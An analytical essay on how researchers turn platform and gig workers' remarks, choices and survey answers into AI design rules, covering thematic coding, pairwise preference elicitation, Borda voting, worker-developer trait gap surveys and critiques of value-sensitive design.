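Clients on Upwork wrote down their AI policies, and freelancers still misread many of them. Workers in design sessions rarely write rules. They complain, tell stories and suggest features, and researchers must turn hours of talk into norms that a developer can implement and an auditor can check.

Suppose a driver says, "Tell me before you lock me out." To turn this remark into a rule, a researcher might label it, group it with similar remarks, name the value behind them, state a norm, and write a testable requirement. At each step, the researcher makes choices that the driver did not make.

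### From remarks to themes

Researchers call the labels "codes". One researcher might code the driver's remark as "no warning", and another as "fear of losing income". They then group related codes into themes, such as "punishment without a hearing".

Some teams have two people code the same transcripts separately and calculate how often they agree. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis, do not expect two people to produce the same themes, because they regard themes as the researcher's own interpretations. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) followed this approach in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, a study of 12 academics who used chatbots as research assistants. Two members of the team grouped the material separately and then discussed their interpretations, but chose not to calculate an agreement score.

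An agreement score can expose careless coding, but it can miss a mistake that two coders both make because they share an assumption. Seeing which remarks support each theme probably helps readers more, because they can then judge the interpretation themselves.

Researchers also disagree about saturation, the point at which new interviews produce no new themes, which Qian and colleagues used to decide when to stop recruiting. Braun and Clarke object that it fits poorly with reflexive analysis, because a researcher can always find a new interpretation of the same transcripts. Researchers still need some reason to stop, but stopping when themes repeat may miss unusual cases that show where a norm needs exceptions. For example, twenty drivers might all want a warning before the system locks an account, and only the twenty-first might mention stolen accounts.

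### The values hierarchy

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a "values hierarchy" in which values lead to norms, and norms lead to design requirements, which state what the technology has to do. A designer can work down from a value, or start with a feature and ask what it is for.

Here is one way to take the driver's remark through the whole process:

| Step | Result | What the researcher assumed |
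|---|---|---|
| Code | No warning before a lock | The warning matters more than the lock itself |
| Theme | Punishment without a hearing | The remark belongs with complaints about ignored appeals |
| Value | Fair treatment | The driver cares more about fairness than steady income |
| Norm | Platforms should give drivers the reason and a chance to reply before locking an account | A warning is not enough without a chance to reply |
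| Requirement | The app sends the reason and a reply form at least 72 hours before any lock | 72 hours is long enough, and no case is too urgent to wait |

The driver asked only for a warning. If her real worry is rent, the requirement might instead be that the company pays her average daily earnings from the first day of a lock, with no warning required. The researcher could have asked whether she would accept a sudden lock if the company kept paying her.

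Even when people agree on a value, they may understand it differently. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, users should decide what to share and with whom. Fair treatment of drivers could likewise mean a chance to reply, the same threshold for everyone, or rules the company publishes in advance, and each meaning would lead to different software.

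In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) gave people unfinished stories about future technology, such as one about parents ordering a robot nanny, and asked them to fill in the missing part. They write that it is "straightforward to encode" the values in such stories as constraints or preferences. The driver's remark suggests that it is harder than that, though an unfinished story about a locked account would be a good way to find out what she meant.

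Van de Poel also argues that designers should not accept stakeholders' values without question, because people can care about something that is morally wrong. Drivers might agree, for example, that the app should let them avoid passengers of a particular race. But he does not want designers or their clients to decide alone which values count, and suggests that people examine the values together. This is sensible, although it gives whoever runs the discussion a good deal of influence.

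### Writing a rule that software can check

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, use a format that makes conflicts between rules easier to find. Each rule states what must happen when a particular event occurs. It can also include a time limit, after the word "within", and exceptions, after "unless". Two rules for a ride-hailing platform might be:

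- **When** the platform proposes a lock, **then** send the driver the reason and keep the account open for 72 hours.
- **When** a passenger reports an assault, **then** lock the driver's account **within** 10 minutes.

Each rule seems reasonable, but the platform cannot follow both after a report of assault. Silva Junior and colleagues' software looks for such conflicts before anyone builds the system. They demonstrate it with a wearable health monitor where, for example, one rule requires the monitor to alert a caregiver when the patient is at high risk, while another blocks the alert because the patient has asked for privacy.

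The software can find a conflict, but people have to resolve it. They could add "unless someone has reported an assault or the platform suspects a stolen account" to the driver's rule. The platform could then act at once in serious cases, as it can under New York City's rules. The people negotiating the exception would also have to decide how soon a human must review the case and whether the company should pay the driver in the meantime.

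Silva Junior and colleagues treat safety as a fixed constraint, and fairness, privacy and autonomy as values that people can trade off. That may suit a medical device, but on a ride-hailing platform it would favour passengers in their conflict with drivers before anyone had asked the drivers.

### Checking the rule with workers

Researchers can send their findings back to participants and ask whether the findings are right, a practice often called member checking. Few drivers will object to a summary that says they value fair treatment, so their approval reveals little. Researchers can learn more by showing drivers what the proposed rule would do in particular cases, such as three late pick-ups, an accusation of assault, or a login from another country. A driver who dislikes one of the results can then say which part of the rule to change.

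Researchers can also let participants do some of the interpretation from the start. The academics in Arzberger and colleagues' study kept diaries of frustrating exchanges with chatbots for about two weeks, then named the values at risk in workshops. Drivers could do the same with suspensions and warnings. They might still choose a vague word such as "respect", but it would be their interpretation rather than the researcher's.

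### Learning rules from people's choices

Researchers can use software to estimate what matters to people from a series of choices between two options, instead of interpreting interviews. Two studies developed this method, called pairwise elicitation, with people who were not platform workers.

#### Sharing out donated food

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that need it. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share food more equally without making volunteers drive much further.

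Participants saw two imaginary recipients at a time and chose which should get the food. They answered 40 to 50 such questions in the first session. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and a few other factors. From the answers, the software estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor:

score of a recipient = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

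If someone kept choosing poorer areas despite a longer drive, the model gave poverty more weight relative to travel time. It also allowed for inconsistent choices, so a person was more likely, but not certain, to choose the recipient with the higher score.

In a second session, participants could write their own scoring rules. They later compared those rules with a model that the software had learned from their answers, without knowing which was which. Ten of the 15 people who completed every session chose the learned model, and five chose their own rules. One man preferred his own rules even though they predicted 76% of his choices on new questions, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

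The method also affected what people seemed to value. When one staff member wrote rules, she favoured poor areas and those with low incomes. When she chose between pairs, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She picked the model based on those choices as more realistic. Both sets of answers were sincere, so a researcher using only one method would have missed a conflict in her views.

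The researchers also made important choices. Participants in an earlier study had suggested the factors, but the researchers kept only those that came up often and had reliable data. They also left out the people who ate the food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them and partly because those people knew little about how deliveries worked. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead.

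#### Scheduling shifts

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) adapted the method for 25 shift workers, 11 of them in fast food. The workers rated the importance of features such as total hours and weekday shifts. They then made an average of 28 choices between pairs of schedules and 34 choices about which of two imaginary colleagues should get a shift. Finally, they compared the weights they had stated with those the software had learned and picked the set that represented them better.

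The workers wanted quite different schedules, but their ideas of fairness were more alike. Most thought reliable and productive colleagues should come first, followed by those who had received too few hours or unpopular shifts. Few gave much weight to seniority.

Some workers said the exercise taught them what they wanted. One woman first stressed total hours, but after seeing the results she agreed that working only on weekdays mattered most to her. She planned to discuss this with her manager, a practical benefit even if no company uses the software.

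But the schedule models predicted workers' choices correctly only about 56% of the time on average, when guessing would be right about half the time. The fairness models reached 84%. Despite the schedule models' low accuracy, 15 of the 25 workers chose them over their own ratings. Lee and colleagues note that workers paid more attention to the models' weights than to their accuracy. Some may have discovered a real preference, while others may have accepted the software's version because it looked precise. A worker's approval is therefore not enough to show that a model is good, and researchers should also test whether it predicts new choices.

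### Combining different people's rankings

Once each person has a model, the models can be used to vote on each decision. In *WeBuildAI*, every model ranked all the possible recipients for each donation, and the researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count. With three options, the first option in each ranking gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. The option with the most points overall wins.

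Suppose seven drivers consider three rules for suspensions:

- **A:** a week's notice, but no pay during the suspension
- **B:** two days' notice and half pay
- **C:** no notice, but full pay

| Drivers | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two | B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Two | C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **9** | **6** |

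B wins with 9 points, although A has the most first places. This seems fair, since nobody ranks B last and a majority would choose it over either alternative in a direct vote.

However, the result can depend on which options the researcher includes. Suppose the list also has two slightly worse versions of A, with six and five days' notice and no pay. The three drivers who rank A first put both just below it, and the other four put them in the last two places. First place is now worth 4 points and last place 0, so A gets 20 points, B gets 17 and C gets 14. A wins, although no driver has changed their mind about A, B or C. Researchers should therefore let workers help write the list and check whether similar options affect the result.

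Voters can also have unequal weight. All but one of the participants in *WeBuildAI* thought influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to staff and 11% to donors. With three staff members and six donors, each staff member had about eight times as many votes as each donor, though the participants had set these weights themselves.

The researchers tested the combined algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. It shared the food much more equally than staff had, reducing the Gini index (a measure of inequality from 0 to 100) from 68 to 42. It also shortened the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Because the test used old records, it could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

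One volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped create it. Her reaction is a good reason to show participants how the groups differ, even if doing so makes the final result less popular.

### Later work with platform workers

Examples of platform workers building models and voting with them are hard to find. Lee and colleagues suggested in 2021 that drivers' preferences could break ties when several drivers are equally close to a passenger. But Zhang and colleagues, from the same research group, used focus groups and design sessions instead when they studied 24 drivers. Procaccia (2026), who helped develop *WeBuildAI*, still used the food charity as his example in a Harvard lecture this spring.

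Other researchers have estimated gig workers' preferences for different purposes. *Gig-work Management System with Chance-Constraints Verification Algorithm* (2025) describes a survey of 500 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site, who gave the lowest pay they would accept for food deliveries of different lengths. The researchers used the answers to predict whether workers would accept a task. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) tests an algorithm that estimates how much simulated gig workers care about location and uses the estimates to set pay offers. A platform could use such methods to offer each worker as little as they would accept, and workers would gain no say over the pay rule by revealing their preferences.

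Crowd workers also answer pairwise questions about other people's lives. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes a plan to pay 250 people on Mechanical Turk $2.50 each for their views on how to prioritise COVID-19 patients. The same technique could help decide how Mechanical Turk handles rejected work, if Amazon were willing to use the answers.

Questions with fixed options limit what workers can say. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?*, which examines algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. A driver asked to choose between 24 and 72 hours' notice before a suspension cannot say that software should never suspend anyone. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding a "neither" button and asking why people press it, but they would still need a discussion to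 work out a better option.

### Personal settings or one rule for everyone

Averages can hide strong disagreement. Among the shift workers, 18 worked as cashiers. Six liked this task the most of all their tasks, five liked it the least, and seven were neutral. Averaging their answers would make cashiers look indifferent to the task, and a manager who relied on that average could assign it to the people who like it least.

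A Borda count has a related weakness because it records the order of people's choices but not how strongly they feel. A driver who slightly prefers a week's notice has the same influence as one who would lose her home without it. Van de Poel describes a method that protects minorities better. Designers look for "value dams", features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and usually avoid them. But if every objection counts as a dam, one person can block a rule that protects everyone else, so objectors need to explain the harm they expect.

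Personal settings are often better when one worker's choice has little effect on others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) report in *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers* that one driver wanted to stay near home because she was a caregiver, while drivers of hybrid cars used less fuel on local streets than on highways. They propose a phone assistant that would judge each ride offer by the driver's own goals, without needing the platform's cooperation. It would help drivers decide which offers to accept, but it could not make the platform send better offers or prevent the platform from closing an account.

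Settings also have to cover what workers care about. In IFOW's *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who helped build a shift-scheduling prototype, gives the example of a worker who has strong views about shift patterns but can choose only between kinds of task. Unruh also warns about models that rely on old preferences. A driver who has just had a baby should not have to wait for an algorithm to detect that she no longer accepts late rides.

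A common rule makes more sense than personal settings when workers compete for something scarce, such as a morning shift that everyone wants. All three managers in Lee and colleagues' study suggested taking turns. The workers' similar views on fairness might make such a rule easier to agree on, but the sample included many young part-time workers. Full-time workers gave seniority more weight, so a rule based on the average could disadvantage people who had organized their lives around the job.

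Basic protections should also apply to everyone. If drivers could give up their right to notice before a suspension, a platform might offer better rides to those who did, and drivers short of money would find it hard to refuse. The notice rule and its emergency exceptions should therefore be the same for all drivers. Drivers could still choose whether the notice comes by text or phone call, in which language, and whether a union representative gets a copy.

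## Where workers and developers disagree

A session with drivers alone cannot show whether Uber's engineers would have come up with the same notice rule. To find out, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions, with enough people in each group to compare averages.

Ranjit and colleagues recruited 202 workers and 197 developers through Prolific and asked them how an AI system should behave when it helps with tasks from ordinary occupations, such as drafting a contract or running an orientation for new staff. The survey covered 171 tasks. Each of its 12 questions about traits used a five-point scale between two traits, such as practical and imaginative. Workers rated the system they would want, and developers rated the one they would design.

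The trait gap is the difference between the two groups:

trait gap = workers' average rating − developers' average rating

For example, if workers average 2 and developers average 3.5 on a scale from practical (1) to imaginative (5), the gap is −1.5, so the developers want more imagination. Ranjit and colleagues averaged the gaps across the tasks in each economic sector. They counted a sector only if its gap was statistically significant and at least 0.5 points in either direction.

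One study concludes that workers want straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while developers aim for polite, strict and imaginative ones. However, most of the ratings behind this conclusion came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that answered as if it were a worker or a developer. People rated only the original 171 tasks. GPT-4o rated 10,131, and the sector results for traits use the 3,177 of those that AI is most likely to affect.

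| Trait pair | Sectors that met the threshold (of 19) | Average gap in those sectors | Average gap on the original tasks, people | Average gap on the original tasks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward or polite | 16 | 1.617 | 1.211 | 1.936 |
| Tolerant or strict | 5 | 0.890 | 1.064 | 0.651 |
| Practical or imaginative | 2 | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.404 |
| Flexible or determined | 9 | 0.739 | 1.092 | 0.450 |
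| Explainable or fast | 16 | 0.684 | 1.367 | 0.780 |
| Personalised or general | 0 | None | 0.936 | 0.275 |

All of these figures leave out the direction of the gap. The last two columns also leave it out for each separate task, so they can be compared with each other but not with the sector averages.

### Politeness, strictness and imagination

Politeness has the best evidence of the three. The gap appears in 16 sectors and is the second largest in the ratings from people. In GPT-4o's ratings, it is 2.78 points in production and 2.53 in architecture and engineering, but 0.64 in office support. This pattern makes sense, because an engineer who asks whether a part will crack under load needs a blunt answer.

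But the question combined tone with honesty. It asked whether the AI should be "polite even if that means not being fully honest", or sincere and straightforward. Developers and workers who wanted a system to be both courteous and truthful had no good answer to give. Some developers may have paid more attention to the word "polite" than to the rest of the sentence. This single question can't establish that many developers intended to build dishonest tools, though it would be alarming if they did. Ranjit and colleagues also write that workers treat politeness as a delay, but this is the researchers' explanation, since the trait questions asked only for ratings.

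The claim that workers prefer tolerance may be backwards. The scale runs from tolerant to strict, and the researchers subtract the developers' rating from the workers', so a positive gap should mean that workers want the stricter system. The gap is positive in all five sectors that met the threshold, including 1.27 in community and social service and 1.07 in education. Either the researchers reversed the scale without saying so, or GPT-4o gave higher strictness ratings when simulating workers than when simulating developers.

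The gap on imagination met the researchers' threshold in only two sectors, production and transport. Across all 19 sectors, the average gap was in the same direction but below the threshold, at about a third of a point. On the original 171 tasks, this pair had one of the four smallest gaps for both the people and GPT-4o. Workers who monitor power plants may well want less imaginative software than developers would give them, but there is little general disagreement between the two groups on this trait.

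In the ratings from people, workers and developers differed most on whether an AI should explain its decisions or make them quickly and automatically. The paper's summary does not mention this gap. A later analysis of the same survey found that developers leaned towards speed more than workers did. This is probably the most relevant of the 12 questions for platform workers, since so many of them complain about unexplained decisions.

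Workers and developers may also disagree about personalisation. Ranjit and colleagues say that both groups want systems that adapt to the individual, but among the people they surveyed, the gap on personalisation was larger than the gap on imagination. GPT-4o's ratings showed no notable gap on personalisation in any sector.

Some of the disagreement among people must be chance. If workers rate one task a point higher than developers do and another a point lower, the average size of the gap is 1, even though the groups do not differ overall. Some tasks had only a few raters, which produces many such gaps. All 12 averages for people were above 0.8, so the differences between them are more informative than the averages themselves.

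### Who the developers were

The developers had technical jobs but did not necessarily build AI, and many had probably never decided how a product for lawyers or nurses should behave. The products they think they would build may differ from those a company builds after its managers, lawyers and customers have influenced the design.

The two groups also differed in how well they knew the work. Workers rated tasks they knew well from their own occupations. Each developer rated ten tasks from the same pool, but didn't need experience of those tasks to take part. A software engineer asked about drafting a will is an outsider to that work, and a nurse or a teacher might have given similar answers. The researchers could have separated the effect of being a developer from the effect of being an outsider by asking some workers to rate tasks from other occupations.

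Age and gender may also explain part of the gap. About 62% of the workers were women, compared with 28% of the developers, and the workers were on average six years older. The published comparison doesn't adjust for either characteristic. Hiring more women as developers might narrow the gap if women in both groups wanted much the same thing, but if the gap came from knowledge of the job, only people who do the job could provide that knowledge.

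### Asking GPT-4o to be a worker

In one of several checks on GPT-4o's ratings, Ranjit and colleagues measured how consistently people rated the same tasks, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement. For workers, the score was 0.634. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater raised it to 0.742, which the researchers take as evidence that its ratings tracked the workers' judgements.

Adding GPT-4o's ratings after shuffling them at random, so that they no longer matched the tasks, still raised the workers' score by 0.079, compared with 0.108 for the real ratings. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on the ratings matching the tasks. For developers, the shuffled ratings accounted for a little over a third of a much smaller improvement.

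GPT-4o's individual ratings differed from workers' by about 1.1 points and from developers' by about 1.3. People disagreed with one another almost as much, so the model was not an unusually bad rater. But most of the trait gaps between workers and developers are smaller than these errors. Averaging over many tasks would largely cancel errors that go in both directions, but it would not remove a consistent bias.

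On the original tasks, GPT-4o reproduced the rough order of the disagreements. Nine of the 12 pairs fall into the same group (large, medium or small gap) for GPT-4o as for people. It was much worse at reproducing the size of the gaps. It exaggerated the gap on politeness by more than half and reduced the one on personalisation to less than a third of its size among people.

Using one model to simulate both workers and developers risks exaggerating their differences. The model's answers for each group draw on what people have written about that group, including clichés. The differences between the two sets of answers therefore partly reflect stereotypes, and a researcher who has only those answers cannot tell to what extent.

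Simulated participants also have no work experience to draw on. A language model could invent a driver who stops work to look after his father, but it could not find out that a real driver does this, as Zhang and colleagues did. Ranjit and colleagues warn that models may underrepresent people from marginalised groups, and they found GPT-4o's ratings more uniform and optimistic than people's. When rating AI traits for recruiting fundraising volunteers, for example, GPT-4o gave an average of 3.08 out of 4, while people gave 0.94.

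Simulated answers also make statistical tests look stronger than they are. GPT-4o rated 574 tasks in computing and mathematics, which gives a narrow margin of error for that sector. That margin describes how consistent GPT-4o is across tasks. It is very little help in predicting how closely another 200 workers would agree with the model, because rating more tasks does not add people to the sample.

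Simulation is still useful for choosing what to ask in a survey. Researchers could run thousands of tasks through a model, pick those with the largest predicted gaps between workers and developers, and ask people about them. If Ranjit and colleagues had done this with production work, they would know whether its workers and developers really differ by 2.78 points on politeness.

### Which enjoyable tasks AI might reach

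The survey also asked workers what each task meant to them, with 33 questions about matters such as pointless bureaucracy, freedom, happiness and relationships with colleagues. Ranjit and colleagues used patents to estimate which tasks are likely to be exposed to AI, meaning that current or near-future AI could do them or speed them up a lot. They then compared the answers for these tasks with the answers for tasks unlikely to be exposed. These comparisons again rest mainly on GPT-4o's ratings.

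| Quality of the task | Difference for exposed tasks, in points |
|---|---|
| Needs new ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
| Makes the worker feel happy | +0.13 |
| Leaves freedom in how to do it | +0.11 |
| Provides social support | −0.11 |
| Builds relationships | −0.15 |
| Needs awareness of others' emotions | −0.21 |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |

Producing an art director's first layout is an example of an exposed task, while counselling a student is less exposed. The differences cast doubt on the common promise that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the interesting parts, but they are too small on a five-point scale to show that AI mainly threatens enjoyable work.

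The workers' ratings agreed with GPT-4o's on all of these seven qualities except creativity, which has the largest difference in the table. Ranjit and colleagues say that the workers "tended to underestimate the novelty of tasks" and that the model made finer distinctions. That is possible, since someone who designs layouts every day may stop noticing how inventive the work is. But the researchers chose these workers because they knew the tasks well, and workers are better judges than a model of whether their own jobs need new ideas.

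Workers also do not necessarily object when their tasks are exposed to AI. A freelance illustrator may enjoy sketching but still want AI to produce rough versions for a client who keeps changing their mind.

### Tasks that workers would hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations between January and May 2025, recruited through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. For each task they knew, workers rated how much they would want an AI to do it for them completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job.

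Workers' average rating of automation was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Few tasks drew strong views on average, with about 7% averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less. Among workers who were at least moderately in favour, the most common reason, given in 69% of cases, was that automation would free time for more valuable work. This supports the idea that people want to give up some of their work, but that also depends on what happens to the time they save. An employee may get to spend it on something better, while a freelancer who charges by the hour may earn less.

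Shao and colleagues also asked how much collaboration between person and AI each task would need. An equal partnership was the most common answer in 45.2% of occupations, and workers generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. This is consistent with what Imteyaz and colleagues found in their much smaller sessions with freelancers. However, the researchers report the answers as what workers desire, although the question asked what the task would need, and a translator might think a machine needs her corrections but wish it didn't.

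The comparison group was 52 AI researchers and practitioners, who judged what AI could do but did not say what they would like to build. If a worker wants a task automated and an expert thinks AI can't do it yet, their values don't conflict. The experts' judgements date from early 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since, so AI may now be able to do many of the tasks they thought it couldn't.

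To find out what companies were building, Shao and colleagues matched tasks to start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a large investor. Of these matches, 41% involved tasks that workers were less keen to automate. The other 59% involved tasks that workers did want automated, so the result is less gloomy than the paper suggests. The mismatch with actual use was sharper, as the ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in an earlier study. Some of these occupations may be small, so the figure does not prove that developers neglected them.

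### From disagreements to incidents

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* that disagreements about traits cause harm. They combined Ranjit and colleagues' survey with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mostly from news reports. They attribute 83% of workplace incidents to mismatches between an AI system's traits and the traits workers wanted, and 74% of mismatches to developers.

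These percentages count different things. An incident can involve several tasks, such as legal research and drafting, and the paper calls each task in an incident a "task occurrence".

| Stage of the analysis | Incidents | Task occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| In the database | 1,256 | Not counted |
| At work | 286 | Not counted |
| Involving one of the surveyed tasks | 214 | 482 |
| With a trait mismatch | 179 | 378 |
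| With a mismatch attributed to developers | Not reported | 293 |

The 83% is 179 of 214 incidents, a total that excludes workplace incidents involving none of the surveyed tasks. The 74% covers only task occurrences that already had a mismatch, although 293 of 378 is 77.5%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Of all 482 task occurrences, 61% were attributed to developers. Neither the 83% nor the 74% means that developers caused three-quarters of workplace incidents.

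#### How a failure becomes a mismatch

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used GPT-5 to assess, from news reports, whether the AI in each incident had shown the opposite of a trait that workers wanted, and whether the incident would still have happened without that behavior. Two researchers reviewed its answers for 100 incidents and largely agreed with them. Reviewing an existing answer is easier than reaching one independently, so this check may make the method look more reliable than it is.

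A single mismatch on any of the 12 pairs, in any task, was enough for the whole incident to count as mismatched. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of mismatched occurrences, was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be precise. The survey defines "basic" as fast and simple "even if less perfect". Almost any AI that makes a mistake at work will fit this description, and few workers would ask for less precision in a task that matters. Much of the 83% may therefore reflect only that the AI made an error.

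The legal incidents have the same problem. A South African legal team used an AI research tool that invented cases, which ended up in an urgent court filing. The paper classes this as an AI that was too imaginative for lawyers who wanted a practical one. But a developer who favours imagination in legal research presumably wants new arguments, not made-up judgments.

The database also contains only failures. If 83% of the AI systems that work without incident have similar mismatches, mismatches do not make incidents more likely. To test this, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues would need a comparison group of systems that did the same tasks without a reported incident.

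Politeness was the largest gap in the sector results, but the AI was too polite in only 0.4% of mismatched occurrences. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues suggest that such failures may take time to appear or may not be newsworthy. Another explanation is that a long-winded, deferential assistant mostly wastes people's time. In either case, the size of a disagreement does not reliably predict how much harm it does.

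#### Blaming developers who were not there

The paper attributes a mismatch to developers if the surveyed developers preferred a different trait from the workers for that task. But those 197 developers did not build the systems in the incidents, so their answers cannot show who was at fault. A company might have built a hasty system against its engineers' advice, or tried to build a careful one and failed. The test for disagreement is also unclear, because the paper sometimes requires opposite preferences and sometimes only a gap of more than half a point. Under the looser test, workers who rate precision at 4.6 and developers who rate it at 4.0 count as disagreeing, although both want it.

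The incident closest to platform work involves Amazon Flex, whose drivers deliver parcels for the company. Its software dismissed drivers with little human involvement. It relied mainly on punctuality and penalised drivers for traffic and bad weather. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues match this case to a human resources task, analysing employment data, so the "workers" whose wishes they compare with the software are human resources staff rather than drivers. These staff wanted a system that explained its decisions and let people challenge them, and the dismissed drivers would surely have wanted the same.

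Workers and the people who operate algorithmic management might disagree about some things. Someone who handles thousands of appeals could reasonably want software that rejects weak ones quickly, while a driver would want a person to read her appeal. Surveying the operators therefore can't replace surveying the workers.

### What crowd workers value

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed crowd workers as a separate group, comparing 755 of them with 175 AI practitioners and a representative sample of 743 people in the United States. Participants picked the five most important values for AI from a list of 12, including privacy, safety, fairness and performance. They then rated values in particular situations and chose between conflicting values. For example, they said whether developers should collect more sensitive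 data to make a system's predictions more accurate.

On average, practitioners rated the values as less important than the other groups did. They were also more likely than the general public to prioritize fairness, while the public put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. According to a summary in *From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025), the crowd workers' priorities were close to the public's.

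This complicates the idea that developers care about technical performance and everyone else cares about ethics. A lower average rating might mean that practitioners care less, or that they know more about what it takes to put each value into practice. Making everyone pick five values avoids part of this problem, because even people who rate everything "very important" have to choose. Ranjit and colleagues' trait pairs force a similar choice, but they can also make people choose between traits that are compatible, such as politeness and honesty.

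Views also differed within the groups. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other respondents did. People with liberal views were more likely to prioritise fairness, but people who had experienced discrimination were not. A company that consulted five crowd workers could therefore get quite different priorities depending on which five it chose.

Jakesch and colleagues asked about AI that diagnoses patients, assesses loans, places advertisements and recommends films. They included crowd workers because these workers already produce data for evaluating AI and might also help assess its ethics. They did not ask about software that rejects a crowd worker's finished task without payment. A worker who puts privacy first when a bank is involved might put accountability first when her own wages are at stake. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and daily chatbot use may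 have changed what all three groups worry about.

### What sessions can add to a survey

Surveys reach people in many occupations and let researchers compare groups that would never attend the same workshop. Participants can criticise AI without a client or manager hearing it. If the sample is representative, a survey can also show how common an opinion is.

A survey fixes the questions in advance and records answers without the reasons for them. To learn people's reasons, Roberts and Zarrin interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. They gave each of them three dilemmas built around the 12 values that Jakesch and colleagues had used. One dilemma concerned software that schedules workers' shifts and might disadvantage some groups.

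Most participants rarely mentioned the values. Some argued from the law and the customer's right to decide, and a software engineer said that responsibility lies with "the people using the tool". Others talked about safeguards, such as having a human make the final decision. A third approach was openly moral, as when a product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong". Eleven people are too few to show how common each approach is, but the interviews do show that a practitioner who ticks "fairness" on a list may think that being fair to the scheduled workers is the customer's job, which the earlier survey could have missed.

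Shao and colleagues included a short interview in their survey, in which people spoke about their work before rating tasks. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed worries or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% mainly distrusted the AI's accuracy and 23% mainly feared losing their job. Speaking is quicker than typing and brings out concerns that nobody listed in advance. But the interview doesn't let workers question one another or bargain with a developer, and the researchers used a language model to sort the recordings into topics.

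None of these surveys compared the views of platform workers with those of the people who build their platforms. Researchers could do so with the test cases for the notice rule: late pick-ups, a report of assault and a login from another country. They could ask several hundred drivers, and as many of a platform's developers as would answer, whether the software should lock the account in each case before a human reviews it. If the two groups disagreed only about the login, they could spend the two hours of a joint session on stolen accounts.

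## How much weight workers' input should have

Such a survey might find that four in five drivers want a human to check a foreign login before the software locks the account, while most developers want the lock to come first. The company would then know where the groups disagree, but not which rule to adopt. The right rule depends partly on how many of these logins come from thieves, how much harm a mistaken lock does and who suffers it.

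### Popular rules and justified rules

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised a version of this problem as a criticism of value-sensitive design. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* draws on her work to describe three weaknesses of the method. Designers follow what stakeholders value without asking whether stakeholders ought to value it. Designers also have no moral basis for trading one value off against another, and they can hide their own judgements behind the consultation and claim a moral authority they haven't earned.

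The fact that people hold certain values does not by itself justify them, as *Ethics and Values in Design* explains. Philosophers often call the mistake of assuming otherwise the naturalistic fallacy. In 2026, *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* still described the difficulty of telling defensible values from user preferences as the method's main limitation.

Batya Friedman developed value-sensitive design with Peter Kahn. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, she and David Hendry decline to adopt one ethical theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". Instead, they offer designers a starting list of values that includes privacy, autonomy, accountability and human welfare. This is reasonable, since no company can wait for philosophers to agree. But a platform can't use the list to decide what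 to do when a driver's autonomy conflicts with a passenger's welfare.

Designers could also try to set aside non-moral values. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some authors count morning tea and a walk in the woods as values, and proposes that moral values should override these. This would help with trivial requests but not with most real disputes. A company that instantly locks drivers' accounts will call passenger safety a moral value, and drivers will say the same about a fair hearing.

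Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* describes an approach that examines whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable, as well as whether people accept the design. Manders-Huits and Zimmer proposed adding a "values advocate" to the design team, who could do this examining, but on a ride-hailing platform the company would probably pay that person's salary, which could compromise their independence.

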